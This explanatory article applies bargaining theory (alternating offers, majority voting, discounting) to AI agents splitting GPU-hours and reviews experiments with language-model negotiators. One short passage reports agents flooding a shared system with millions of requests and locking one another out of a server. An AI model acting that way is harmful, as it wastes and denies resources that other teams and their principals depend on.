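# How AI agents divide a shared resource through bargaining and unverifiable messages

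## Dividing a shared resource: the setting and the terms

Parties bargain when they would all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, coalition partners over ministries, and heirs over furniture. Economists have modeled bargaining mathematically since the mid-twentieth century, and two of these models matter most here. In one, two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. In the other, one member of a group proposes a division and the whole group votes on it.

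The parties can also be AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a database or a web browser. The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Agents use up limited resources, mostly computing time and money. When several agents draw on one supply, somebody or something has to decide how much each one gets.

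### Five agents and 250 GPU-hours

Suppose a company has 250 GPU-hours to give away. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Five teams want the hours, and agents A, B, C, D and E each represent one team. The company has told the agents to settle the split among themselves by a fixed procedure. A random draw picks one agent to propose a division, for instance 90 hours for itself, 80 each for two others and nothing for the remaining two. All five agents then vote, and the proposal passes if at least three vote yes.

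Each time a proposal fails, a fifth of the remaining hours are lost because the machines sit idle while the agents argue. The 250 hours shrink to 200 after one failed vote, 160 after two and 128 after three. After each failure, a new draw picks the next proposer, possibly the same agent.

These numbers come from a laboratory experiment in Agranov and Tergiman (2014), *Communication in multilateral bargaining*. Groups of five students used this procedure to divide 250 tokens, which they could exchange for dollars. The procedure goes back to a model of legislatures that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989.

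### The terms

An agent's *payoff* is what the outcome is worth to it. In the example, this is the number of GPU-hours its team gets, regardless of what the other four teams get. An agent's *fallback* is what it gets if the group never agrees. Here the fallback is zero because the hours expire. If team C owned an old machine good for 30 hours of the same work, C's fallback would be 30, and C would lose less than the others if the talks broke down.

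The *discount factor*, written δ, is the fraction of its value that a share keeps if the agents agree one round later. In the example δ = 0.8, so two fifths of the block is worth 100 hours in the first round and 80 in the second. δ is close to 1 when the agents are patient or the resource keeps its value, and close to 0 when the resource expires quickly, such as spare capacity tonight that is worth nothing tomorrow.

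The *proposer* is the agent whose turn it is to suggest a division. An agent's *recognition probability* is its chance of becoming the next proposer, here one in five for every agent. Its *proposer power* is the extra share it gets because it makes the proposal. The size of that extra share depends a good deal on the *voting rule*, the number of yes votes a proposal needs. When three of five votes are enough, the proposer can leave out two agents. If it gives them nothing and divides the resource with the two whose votes it needs, those three form a *minimum winning coalition*, the smallest group whose votes can pass a proposal. *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2025) examines the unanimity rule, under which every member must consent, so the proposer cannot replace one agent's vote with that of another who would accept less.

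When D decides how to vote, it has to compare the offer with its *continuation value*, which is what an agent can expect if the current proposal fails and bargaining goes on. After a failed vote in the first round, 200 hours are left, and before the next draw nothing distinguishes the five agents from one another. If the second round ends in agreement, and luck alone decides who proposes and who gets left out, each agent can expect a fifth of 200, or 40 hours. This is an average, since some agents will get much more and others nothing. For an agent that cares only about hours, 40 is also its *reservation share*, the smallest share for which it will vote yes. D should accept 45 hours and refuse 35.

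The continuation value is easy to confuse with the fallback. D's fallback is zero, but D should still turn down 35 hours because bargaining continues after a failed vote, and D can expect to get more than 35 hours from it.

Suppose D announces that it will vote no on anything below 100 hours. If the others believe it, the threat works, and D never has to carry it out. But if the proposer offers D 60 hours anyway and D's vote is decisive, voting no would mean giving up 60 hours for an expected 40, so D would do better to vote yes. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points that the agents never reach. The requirement about unreached points rules out D's threat, because D would gain by abandoning it at the point where it had to be carried out.

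Even so, many sets of strategies can pass this test in a game with several voters. Theorists therefore usually look for a *stationary equilibrium*, a subgame perfect equilibrium in which agents act the same way in every equivalent round, whatever happened before. Suppose B proposed first and offered E nothing, the vote failed, and the draw now picks E. In a stationary equilibrium, E does not punish B for that offer, and B is as likely as anyone else to be included in E's coalition. As Agranov and Tergiman note, the voting game has only one stationary equilibrium, which is why the theory can give definite numbers.

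The agents may also talk. In one version of the laboratory game, all five members could send any messages, to everyone or to a chosen few, after the draw picked a proposer and before the proposal came. Such messages are called *cheap talk* because they don't directly change anyone's payoff, bind nobody and can't be verified. E might privately tell the proposer that it would accept 30 hours, then vote against an offer of 30. A usage record signed by the cluster itself would not be cheap talk, because the proposer could check it.

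A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the company sends each agent a private memo stating that the block holds 250 hours, and all five read it, they all know the figure, but A cannot be sure that B has read its memo. A might then think B believes the block holds 400 hours, expect B to hold out for more, and adjust its offers accordingly, although both know the right number. An announcement in a channel that all five visibly follow would come much closer to common knowledge.

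### Bargaining, auctions and central allocation

A company can divide GPU-hours with a scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, which is simpler than having five agents bargain over them. *Scepsy* (2026) describes a scheduler for workflows that combine several language models. It enumerates possible allocations, predicts how well each would perform, and ranks them. The models don't request a share and can't refuse one. Suppose a small model that prepares text for searching takes one second per request and a large model that writes the answers takes twelve. The small model should then get about a thirteenth of the processing power. A whole GPU would be a quarter of a four-GPU cluster, so the scheduler splits single GPUs into fractions.

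A more complex allocation rule does not always work better. In a simulation in *Adaptive GPU Resource Allocation for Multi-Agent Collaborative Reasoning in Serverless Environments* (2025), a central allocator adjusted each agent's share every second to match the incoming work. The average delay was 111.9 seconds, compared with 110.3 seconds under an equal split and 756.1 seconds when agents took turns using the hardware. Commercial providers use a coarser method, sorting customers into tiers. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) lists three: machines dedicated to a single customer, reserved capacity with guaranteed throughput, and a standard tier that everybody shares, with speed that varies with the load.

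An auction replaces the rule with prices. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested language-model agents on the Kelly mechanism, which divides a resource in proportion to bids. If A bid 60 credits for the 250 hours and the other four agents bid 10 each, A would receive 150 hours and the others 25 apiece. The agents have no proposal to vote down, so one that dislikes the result can only bid differently next time. In this test, the agents did not know how many rivals they had.

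The owner of a shared resource can also decide who gets it. Google has tried both a market and allocation by its leadership, according to former employees quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Google Brain was one of the company's two AI laboratories until they merged in 2023. Its researchers used to receive credits to buy chip time at a price that moved with demand, and some pooled their credits and spent those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Access now depends far more on what the leadership considers important, and in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months. Other firms set caps. Uber allows each employee $1,500 worth of tokens (the chunks of text by which AI companies charge) per month for each coding tool, according to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to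 curtail soaring AI costs*.

Bargaining tends to return, though, when someone can walk away. When the researcher Anna Goldie was about to leave Google to found a company, it offered her more computing power to stay. She had a good fallback and left anyway.

Bargaining differs from all these arrangements in that the split needs the consent of parties who could withhold it. For AI agents, this happens under two conditions. First, the agents must have different *principals* (the people or organisations they act for), because five agents working for one team have no reason to fight over whose job gets the hours. Second, either no one has authority over all of the principals, as with agents of separate companies, or someone has it and chooses not to use it. The running example is of the latter kind. The company could impose a split at any moment, but it may not know what the hours are worth to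 each team, whereas the teams' agents might.

Agents may also have no procedure for dividing a resource. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means to coordinate. They flooded the system with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a different test, agents with incompatible jobs on a shared server sometimes agreed on a truce and sometimes locked each other out. Neither case is bargaining in the models' sense, because the models start from rules that everyone follows.

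### Where AI agents divide resources in 2026

Agents with different principals bargain over a common pool of compute or money in tests, but as of October 2026 there seems to be no well-documented deployed system in which they do. Companies that have described how they divide AI resources use a scheduler, a price or a manager.

Some of the conditions for it are in place, however. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the AI company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Many agents are therefore working for different people inside one firm, though not necessarily negotiating with one another. Anthropic describes true multiagent systems as still in their infancy, saying that agents cooperate well when one can treat another as a tool but struggle when they are peers with their own goals and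 no clear hierarchy.

The test closest to the running example comes from telecommunications. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two agents represent two "slices" of a mobile network, one for fast broadband and one for connections that must be reliable and nearly instant. The agents have to split fixed amounts of bandwidth and processor capacity. Each checks the other's proposal against its own requirements and may answer with a counter-proposal. The language model supplies only the counter-proposal, and a conventional control algorithm then searches near that proposal for a feasible split. *MAGPIE*, by Juneja, Albalak and colleagues (2025), includes a benchmark task in which the agents of three team leads divide 200 GPUs.

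The tests with real stakes have involved trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had an agent buy and sell belongings for them with a budget of $100. The employees could not intervene once the market had opened. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods. Selling a bicycle is similar in structure to splitting a block of GPU-hours. If the seller would take $40 and the buyer would pay $80, the price determines how they split the $40 difference. In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents from six offices haggled over books after chatting with each owner for about five minutes. Given a pair of books, the agent ranked them in the same order as its owner 61% of the time.

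Current preparations suggest that wider use may not be far off. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, relaying a Financial Times report, says Anthropic is consulting law firms about norms for agents that negotiate, including when an agent should go back to its user. After Project Deal, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) calls agents that complete transactions "not practical yet", partly because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices. This view deserves some caution because Cognizant, a consultancy, has its own solution to sell. In its demonstration, the agents only gather information, and ordinary code computes the price and makes the deal binding.

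### What the models take for granted

Bargaining theory starts from a simpler situation than any of these. The agents know what there is to divide, and every agent knows every payoff. For example, A knows that C wants GPU-hours for their own sake, how much an hour is worth to C, and what C's fallback is. The agents also know one another's patience, so they don't have to guess that δ = 0.8 from how quickly an agent gives in. All of this is common knowledge, as are the order of moves and the voting rule.

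Finally, agreements are binding. Once three agents have voted yes, each team gets the hours the proposal assigned it, and a team that got nothing cannot reopen the negotiation or use idle machines. The messages the agents sent each other before the vote are not binding.

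## Two agents taking turns to make offers

Suppose teams C, D and E have dropped out, leaving agents A and B to divide 100 GPU-hours. A proposes a split. B can accept it, which ends the bargaining, or refuse and make the next proposal, to which A responds in the same way. The discount factor δ applies as before, and both fallbacks are zero. Economists call this procedure *alternating-offers bargaining*. Neither agent can turn to a third whose vote would require a smaller share, so the split depends on how much each loses by waiting and on whose turn it is to propose.

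### With a known last round

The game is easiest to solve when it has a fixed number of rounds, because the agents can reason backwards from the last one. In this example, both agents have a discount factor of δ = 0.9.

With one round, A proposes and B can only accept or end up with nothing. B would accept even a tiny share, so A keeps practically all 100 hours. (In the exact equilibrium B accepts an offer of zero, since refusing would gain it nothing.)

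With two rounds, B can refuse A's offer and become the last proposer. B would then keep all 100 hours, which are worth 90 hours to it in the first round, so A has to offer 90 and keeps 10. With three rounds, a refusal would make B the proposer in a two-round game, where the proposer keeps 10. Those 10 hours are worth 9 to B now, so A offers 9 and keeps 91. With four rounds, B would keep 91 hours if it refused. Those are worth 81.9 to B now, so A offers 81.9 and keeps 18.1.

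Each step is the same. The proposer gives the responder exactly what the responder would get by refusing, and keeps the rest:

proposer's share = 1 − δ × next proposer's share

If the agents have different discount factors, the δ in this rule is the responder's discount factor, because the responder would have to wait. Ingolf Ståhl of the Stockholm School of Economics published the method in 1972.

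| Rounds in the game | First proposer's share at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 18.1% |
| 12 | 37.8% |
| 13 | 66.0% |
| no limit | 52.6% |

The shares swing because the last proposer is in the strongest position, and the first proposer is also the last only if the number of rounds is odd. The swing fades slowly as the number of rounds grows. At δ = 0.9, the game must have at least 38 rounds for the first proposer's share to be within one percentage point of its value in a game with no limit on rounds.

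### Without a last round

Most negotiations have no round that both sides know will be the last, so they can't be solved by working backward from the end. Ariel Rubinstein solved this version in 1982, using the fact that A faces the same game each time it is A's turn to propose.

Write *a* for the share A keeps whenever A proposes, and *b* for the share B keeps whenever B proposes. A's discount factor is δ1 and B's is δ2. If B refuses A's offer, B proposes next and keeps *b*, which is worth δ2 × *b* now. A must offer that much. The same reasoning applies when B proposes, which gives two equations:

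a = 1 − δ2 × b

b = 1 − δ1 × a

Putting the second into the first gives a = 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2 × a, and therefore

a = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

This derivation assumes that A keeps the same share each time it proposes. The assumption excludes no other subgame perfect equilibrium, because Rubinstein proved that none exists. A short version of the argument uses the best and worst shares that A could get as proposer in any such equilibrium. When B proposes, it never has to leave A more than δ1 times A's best share. This sets a minimum on what B can get, and so a maximum on what A can get, which equals the formula above. The same reasoning from A's worst share gives a minimum for A at the same value, so A's best and worst shares are equal.

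If both agents have δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 52.6 of the 100 hours, and the other agent, B, gets 47.4. B has no reason to refuse, because the 52.6 hours it would get by proposing in the next round are worth only 47.4 hours now. The possibility of delay affects the split even though the agents agree at once.

Now suppose A has δ = 0.9 and B has δ = 0.8. If A proposes first, it gets 0.2/0.28 of the 100 hours, or 71.4 hours. If B proposes first, A still gets 64.3 hours. Proposing first therefore adds about 7 hours to A's share, considerably less than A's greater patience adds.

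### As delay becomes costless

Proposing first helps an agent only because the responder would lose something by waiting. When both agents are equally patient, the first proposer gets 5.3 hours more than the other agent at δ = 0.9 and 0.5 hours more at δ = 0.99. This difference shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

Software agents can exchange offers quickly, which has the same effect. Suppose that an hour's delay still reduces the value of A's share by a tenth and B's by a fifth, but the agents now exchange offers every few seconds. Another round then reduces the value of either share very little, so who starts hardly matters. The difference in patience still matters, because B loses value about twice as fast as A. As the rounds get shorter, A's share approaches 67.9 hours whoever goes first.

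This limit is related to a result that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. He listed properties that a reasonable agreement should have, such as wasting nothing and treating agents in identical positions alike, and proved that only one division has all of them. That division maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over their fallbacks. With fallbacks of zero, the product of A's hours and B's hours is largest at 50 each. Alternating offers lead to the same division when both agents are equally patient and lose almost nothing by waiting. When one agent is more patient, the limit maximizes a weighted version of Nash's product, in which that agent's gain has the larger weight (here 0.679 against 0.321).

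### Walking away and breaking down

So far both fallbacks have been zero. Now suppose B's team, rather than C's, owns the old machine good for 30 hours, and both agents have δ = 0.9. How much the machine helps B depends on how the talks could end.

In one version, B can stop bargaining at any time and use the machine instead. Economists call this an *outside option*. If A proposes first, B would get 47.4 hours without this option. The machine gives B only 30 hours, so B would lose by leaving, and A can still offer 47.4. If the machine gave B 60 hours, B would leave rather than accept less, so A would have to offer 60 and keep 40.

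In the other version, the hours keep their full value over time, but each refusal carries a one-in-ten chance that the company withdraws the block. If both fallbacks were zero, this risk would have the same effect as δ = 0.9. The 30-hour machine makes refusing better for B, which still gets 30 hours if the talks collapse. Solving the two equations again gives A 36.8 hours and B 63.2. The machine now adds almost 16 hours to B's share because a breakdown hurts B less than A, whereas it added nothing when B had to choose to leave. As the risk per round shrinks, the split approaches 35 to 65, which is Nash's solution with fallbacks of 0 and 30. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky worked out this distinction between choosing to leave and a breakdown in 1986.

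An agent should therefore gain nothing by claiming to have a good alternative if that alternative is worse than the deal being offered and would happen only if the agent chose it.

### What makes a software agent impatient

People discount future gains because they need money soon or might not live to enjoy them. A language model has neither reason, so an agent's discount factor has to come from its situation or its instructions.

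The simplest case has a deadline. If the cluster shuts down for maintenance at midnight and the agents complete one round an hour, they know which round is last, and the agent that makes the last offer has the advantage.

A token budget fits the model less well. Each round costs the agent's owner roughly the same sum for the text the language model reads and writes, whatever the size of the share. Rubinstein's 1982 paper also covers fixed costs, which make the outcome much more lopsided. If each round costs A the equivalent of one hour and B the equivalent of two, A gets all 100 hours when it moves first and 99 when it moves second. A hard cap on tokens also works as a deadline for the agent that would reach it first.

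Experiments usually set an agent's patience with a sentence in the prompt. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic games for language models, uses the warning "Beware of inflation!", followed by the percentage of value the money would lose each round for each player.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, distinguish this prompted patience from the owner's real cost of delay. A round of messages takes seconds, but the delays that cost a company money come from human review and approval. They suggest that, with rounds this short, δ is more naturally read as the chance that the exchange continues for another round than as a preference for getting things early, though they did not test this. The owner can also set the agent's patience to whatever works best.

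Rubinstein's formula implies that an owner should make its agent look as patient as possible to the other side. Liang and Xu tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as buyers and sellers. They told both agents the discount factors and kept the other side's at 0.9. When the owner's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned most as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. But when the owner's true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine earned more as buyers if the prompt understated it, which the formula doesn't explain. Understating it may help because patient agents bargain for too long. Pairs took 3.39 rounds on average when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4.

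### Do language models respond to patience?

They do, and in the direction the theory predicts, but much too weakly.

The main evidence comes from the same supply-chain study, which covers 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it at 60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Each knows the other's discount factor, but only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. In the main test, each model played against itself.

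When the seller was much more patient (a discount factor of 0.9 against the buyer's 0.4), the buyer's equilibrium share of the profit was about 13%, but the models playing buyers got 40.2%. When the discount factors were swapped, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91%, but the models got 70.9%. All nine models split the profit more evenly than in equilibrium. Stronger models from different providers also did this when matched against one another.

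Liang and Xu examined four factors, which together explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share between negotiations. They attribute 90% of that 15% to patience.

The models also took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The equilibrium figure already accounts for any delay caused by the buyer's private information. After discounting, the models lost about a third of the available profit.

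Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a program that follows fixed rules and calls no language model in a competition built on GLEE's games. From its logs they estimated the smallest share that each opponent would accept (its reservation share). For opponents labeled as agents (a mixture of language models and simpler programs) facing a player with δ = 0.95, the typical threshold was 28% if the opponent's own δ was 0.8, and 51 to 52% if it was 1. Rubinstein's formula puts these thresholds at 17% and 100%, so fully patient opponents typically accepted about half when, under the formula, they should have held out for everything.

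In 540 further negotiations, Liang and Xu removed the discount factor from both the prompt and the payoffs, and compared the results with those of pairs in which both sides had a discount factor of 0.9. Bargaining took longer, 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, but the share of the possible profit that the agents realized hardly changed, and neither did the ranking of the providers by how much their buyers got. In Rubinstein's model, the removal should have mattered a great deal, because if neither side loses anything by waiting, the top and bottom of the formula are both zero and the theory no longer predicts a particular split. The models still divided the profit much as before, so the discount factor cannot have been the reason they reached agreements, and it seems to have worked mainly as a cue to settle sooner.

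### Does it matter who moves first?

In the supply-chain test, buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did. This average difference of 1.3 points tells us little about whether the models understood the theory, because the theory predicts two opposing effects. If the seller also knew the demand and there were no last round, moving first would gain the buyer 5 to 9 points, depending on the discount factors. But the agents knew that bargaining would stop after ten rounds, and with an even number of rounds the second mover makes the last offer. If both agents have δ = 0.9, counting back from round ten leaves the first proposer with only 34%.

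In the GLEE competition, opponents that moved second held out for 3 or 4 percentage points more than opponents that moved first. Ståhl's recursion predicts a difference in this direction when the number of rounds is even, because the second mover then makes the last offer. But in a twelve-round game, it predicts a difference of about 20 points for an agent with δ = 0.8 facing one with δ = 0.95. The opponents apparently took little or no account of who would make the last offer.

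People seem to be more sensitive than models to who makes the first offer. Between 2024 and 2025, Shapira and colleagues ran about 33,700 bargaining games among 13 language models, all now well behind the frontier. The 384 versions of the game combined four discount factors for each side with different sums of money and other conditions, such as whether there was a known limit of twelve rounds. They also had people play against one of the models, Gemini 1.5 Flash. People earned more than any model when they moved first, and far less than any model when they moved second.

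When a model opened against a person, the correlation between its first offer and its final payoff was 0.63, compared with 0.18 when a person opened against the model. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the first number they see. This is plausible, but a correlation would also arise if people simply accepted most first offers.

### Habits in place of calculation

Discount factors and turn order explain little of the final split, which depends largely on the agents' tendency to divide the money evenly. In one sample game from the GLEE paper, two models had ten rounds to divide $1,000, and waiting cost the first mover nothing and the second mover 10% a round. Counting back from the second mover's last offer gives the first mover 41%. The first mover asked for 90%, the second mover refused and proposed half each, and the first mover accepted. By the same reasoning, an offer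 of $344 should have been enough in that second round.

Srivastava and Aqlan found the same pull toward equal splits in a far larger sample. In games with hidden discount factors and no known last round, opponents accepted 83% of first offers of exactly half, but only 61% of first offers of 48%. A two-point difference should hardly matter to an agent that compares the offer with its continuation value.

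The split also depends on the model. In Liang and Xu's study, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit when OpenAI's models played themselves, 50% with Google's, and 70% with Alibaba's. The theory predicts no such difference, because any two agents that solve the same game should reach the same split. When the providers' strongest models played each other, Gemini 3 Pro did best in both roles, with 67% as buyer and 48% as seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as seller. Gemini typically opened by claiming 82 to 92% of the profit, and Qwen as seller tended to respond with a price slightly above its costs. Some of the splits also changed when the agents could no longer send messages, which shows that wording had an effect, and this effect differed between models.

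In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied such differences by treating the choice of agent as a game. In this *meta-game*, each side picks an agent to send, and an equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change. The agents divided a set of items that they valued differently. Among nine versions of language models and some simpler programs, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and gave the best balance of total value and fairness. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes.

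A program with a fixed rule will carry out its threats, even when doing so hurts it. This makes the success of a rigid strategy awkward to fit into bargaining theory, which dismisses threats that an agent would abandon. Once an agent knows it is facing such a program, giving in may be its best reply, and the weakness would then be giving in too early or by too much.

### Does equilibrium play pay?

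An agent that calculates correctly can still do badly if its opponents don't. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in an Osaka laboratory bargain over 100 points for at most three rounds, some against each other and others against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The discount factor δ was 0.6 for the first mover and 0.4 for the second. The first mover would take all 100 points in round three, which are worth 60 to it in round two, so the second mover would have to offer 60 in round two and could keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to the second mover in round one, so the first mover should offer 16 at the start and keep 84.

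GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 253 of its 260 openings, and 16 in only one. When the researchers asked for its reasons in separate runs, it usually cited discounting and hardly ever fairness. In one typical answer, it argued that the responder should accept anything from 17 up, and that offering 40 would make acceptance more attractive. The threshold of 17 was nearly right, but the model reached it by wrongly assuming that the responder could take all 100 points in round three, where they would be worth 16. The responder does not propose in that round. The correct calculation also gives 16, but only because of the particular discount factors used.

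As responder, GPT-5.4 was inconsistent. It accepted only 30% of offers of 24 and 62% of offers of 30. After refusing, it usually proposed 60 for the other side and 40 for itself, which is the equilibrium proposal in round two. But by then its 40 points were worth 16, less than the offer it had refused.

People were no closer to the theory. When they moved first, they offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI, and these offers fell by roughly a point per game over ten games. First movers got 57.5% of the realized points when two people bargained and 62.4% when a person moved first against the AI, both well short of the 84% the theory predicts. The first mover was also the more patient side, so these results don't separate the effect of moving first from the effect of patience.

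Against such responders, opening with 40 may well be sensible. People accepted about 86% of the AI's opening offers, and almost 98% in a version where the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay. The instructions for that version mentioned only that participants' own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings. People who turned down 40 would probably reject 16 too, but the experiment cannot show this because the AI almost never made such an offer.

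Srivastava and Aqlan built their competition entry around this problem. The program calculates what Ståhl's recursion or Rubinstein's formula would give it, then adjusts its demands to what earlier players in the same position obtained. Its maximum demand is always between 52% and 80% of the pot. An early version followed the theory more closely and opened by asking for less than half whenever the opponent would have the last offer. Srivastava and Aqlan call this their largest design error. The competition ranks each payoff against earlier payoffs in the same position, and many of those were even splits, so settling for less than half seemed likely to rank low.

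To measure the benefit of the adjustments, the researchers replayed thousands of logged bargaining games with different rules. In replays where the logs determined every response by the opponent, a program that played strictly by the equilibrium scored about 5 to 8 percentile points lower than the final program. A program that always proposed and demanded an even split scored lower by about the same amount. The replays probably exaggerate these differences, since one change that the researchers also tested live had only about half the effect there.

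## Several agents voting on one agent's proposal

When all five teams take part, a proposer can seek another agent's vote if one agent demands too much for its own. A proposer facing a single opponent doesn't have this advantage. Between two equally patient agents, proposing first was worth a few hours, and nothing once they lost nothing by waiting. With voting, proposing first is worth far more, and most of the advantage remains even if the agents lose nothing by waiting.

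In the running example, n = 5 agents divide 250 GPU-hours with δ = 0.8. A randomly drawn agent proposes a division, the agents vote on it immediately, and a new proposer is drawn each time a proposal fails. These rules come from Baron and Ferejohn (1989). *Bargaining in Legislatures* is about legislators seeking benefits for their own districts.

### What a vote costs

Let *v* be the fraction of the resource that an agent can expect before the draw. In a stationary equilibrium, *v* does not change from round to round, and it is the same for every agent because the agents are alike. An agent that votes no can expect a fraction *v* of a resource that has shrunk to δ of its size, so the proposer must offer it δ*v* to get its vote. Under simple majority, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides its own.

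Before the draw, an agent has a 1/n chance of becoming the proposer and paying for those votes. It has an (n − 1)/(2n) chance of being one of the partners whose votes the proposer buys. Together these give

v = (1/n) × [1 − δv(n − 1)/2] + [(n − 1)/(2n)] × δv

The amount an agent expects to pay for votes equals the amount it expects to receive for its own, so the two cancel and v = 1/n. A vote therefore costs δ/n, and the proposer keeps

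1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

In the example, the proposer must again offer 40 hours to win a vote. It gives 40 hours to each of two partners and nothing to the other two agents, and keeps 170. The 40 hours match D's continuation value. After a failed vote, D has a one-in-five chance of proposing and keeping 136 hours, and a two-in-five chance of being a partner and getting 32, for an average of 27.2 + 12.8 = 40 hours.

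The solution requires each agent to vote as if its own vote decided the outcome. Otherwise, all five could vote for a proposal that most of them dislike, because no agent could change the result by voting no alone. The proposers must also spread their choice of partners evenly. If everyone always picked C and D, those two could expect more than E from the next round, so a proposer would have to offer them a larger share and would do better to pick E.

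Of the proposer's 170 hours, 40 are what it could expect if its proposal failed. Another 50 are hours that a failed vote would destroy, all of which the proposer keeps by reaching agreement now. The remaining 80 are what the two agents it leaves out could together expect after a failed vote. As δ approaches 1, the saving from avoiding delay disappears, but the proposer can still leave two agents out, so its share approaches 150 hours and each partner's approaches 50. In a group of 51 with δ close to 1, the proposer keeps about 51% and each of its 25 partners gets about 2%.

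Agranov and Tergiman note that people take much less than this as proposers when they cannot talk before the vote. Non-stationary equilibria also allow other splits if the agents are patient enough.

### How many votes a proposal needs

If a proposal needs q votes, including the proposer's own, the proposer buys q − 1 of them. The payments cancel as before, so each vote still costs δ/n, and

proposer's share = 1 − δ(q − 1)/n

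| Votes needed | Proposer keeps | Partners, at 40 hours each | Agents with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 hours | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 210 hours | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 170 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 130 hours | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 90 hours | 4 | 0 |

Under unanimity the proposer keeps 90 hours. It can't leave anyone out, so its whole advantage over the others is the 50 hours that a delay would have lost. If delay lost no hours, all five agents would get 50.

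Before the draw, an agent can expect an average of 50 hours in every row of the table, whatever the voting rule. The rule only changes how unequal the result will be. An agent that cares only about its average has no reason to prefer one rule, but a team that cannot manage with zero hours should want unanimity.

Agreement may take longer under unanimity, though. In the solution above, the agents agree at once under every rule because the proposer knows the smallest share each responder will accept. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) found that when responders also have reasons to signal toughness, they are more willing to accept a given share under majority rule. Under unanimity, the proposer often does better with an offer that might be rejected.

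### Amendments from the floor

So far, agents have voted on each proposal as soon as it was made. Legislatures call this a *closed rule*. Under an *open rule*, others may amend the proposal before the vote. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, analyzed a simple version in which another draw picks one of the remaining agents. That agent can either send the proposal to a vote by endorsing it or replace it with one of its own. Replacing it uses up a round, and then another agent gets the same choice about the new proposal.

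The proposer must offer more for an endorsement than for a vote because an agent that withholds its endorsement becomes the next proposer. With five agents and δ = 0.8, the proposer gets 127 hours under Britz and Gersbach's equations, and each of two partners gets 61. The remaining two agents still get nothing. The proposer doesn't know which agent the draw will pick, and satisfying all four would take too many hours, so it accepts an even chance that its proposal will be replaced. The agents lose one round on average, which lowers the expected value of the block from 250 hours to 208. The split is more equal than under a closed rule, but before the first draw each agent can expect about 42 hours instead of 50.

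Baron and Ferejohn had also solved the open rule, assuming that an agent willing to vote for a proposal would be willing to endorse it. Britz and Gersbach point out that an agent might prefer to replace a proposal but still vote for it once someone else has endorsed it. The proposer can then offer a few agents a large enough share to win their endorsement, and offer a smaller share to the others whose votes it needs. In groups of up to seven very patient agents, this doesn't change the number of endorsers. But in a group of 51, the proposer seeks only seven endorsements instead of 25, and the expected delay rises from one round to about six.

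Delay can also cancel the benefit of a fairer split. With 51 agents and δ = 0.5, it destroys two thirds of the expected surplus, and even the agents that don't propose get slightly less on average than under a closed rule. These results cover one simple family of strategies, and Britz and Gersbach do not rule out other stationary equilibria. In laboratory experiments, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) also found longer delays and more equal splits when amendments were possible.

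### Unequal chances of proposing

The draw can give agents different chances. Suppose A's recognition probability is 25% and the other four agents' are 18.75% each. In the game without a last round, A still expects exactly 50 hours despite its higher chance of being drawn.

The reason is that an agent likely to propose later has more to gain from a failed vote, so it requires a larger share to vote yes. If A could expect more than the others from the next round, every other proposer would leave A out and seek votes from agents who would accept less. A's expected share would then fall until A would accept the same offer as everyone else. If A has a 25% chance of being chosen to propose, this happens when the other proposers include A a quarter of the time instead of half the time.

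When A's chance of proposing reaches about 29%, the other proposers never include A, so they cannot offset a further increase. A higher chance of proposing benefits A only above this point. At 40%, A can expect 71 hours, while each of the others expects 45. Doubling A's chance of proposing has raised its expected share by less than half.

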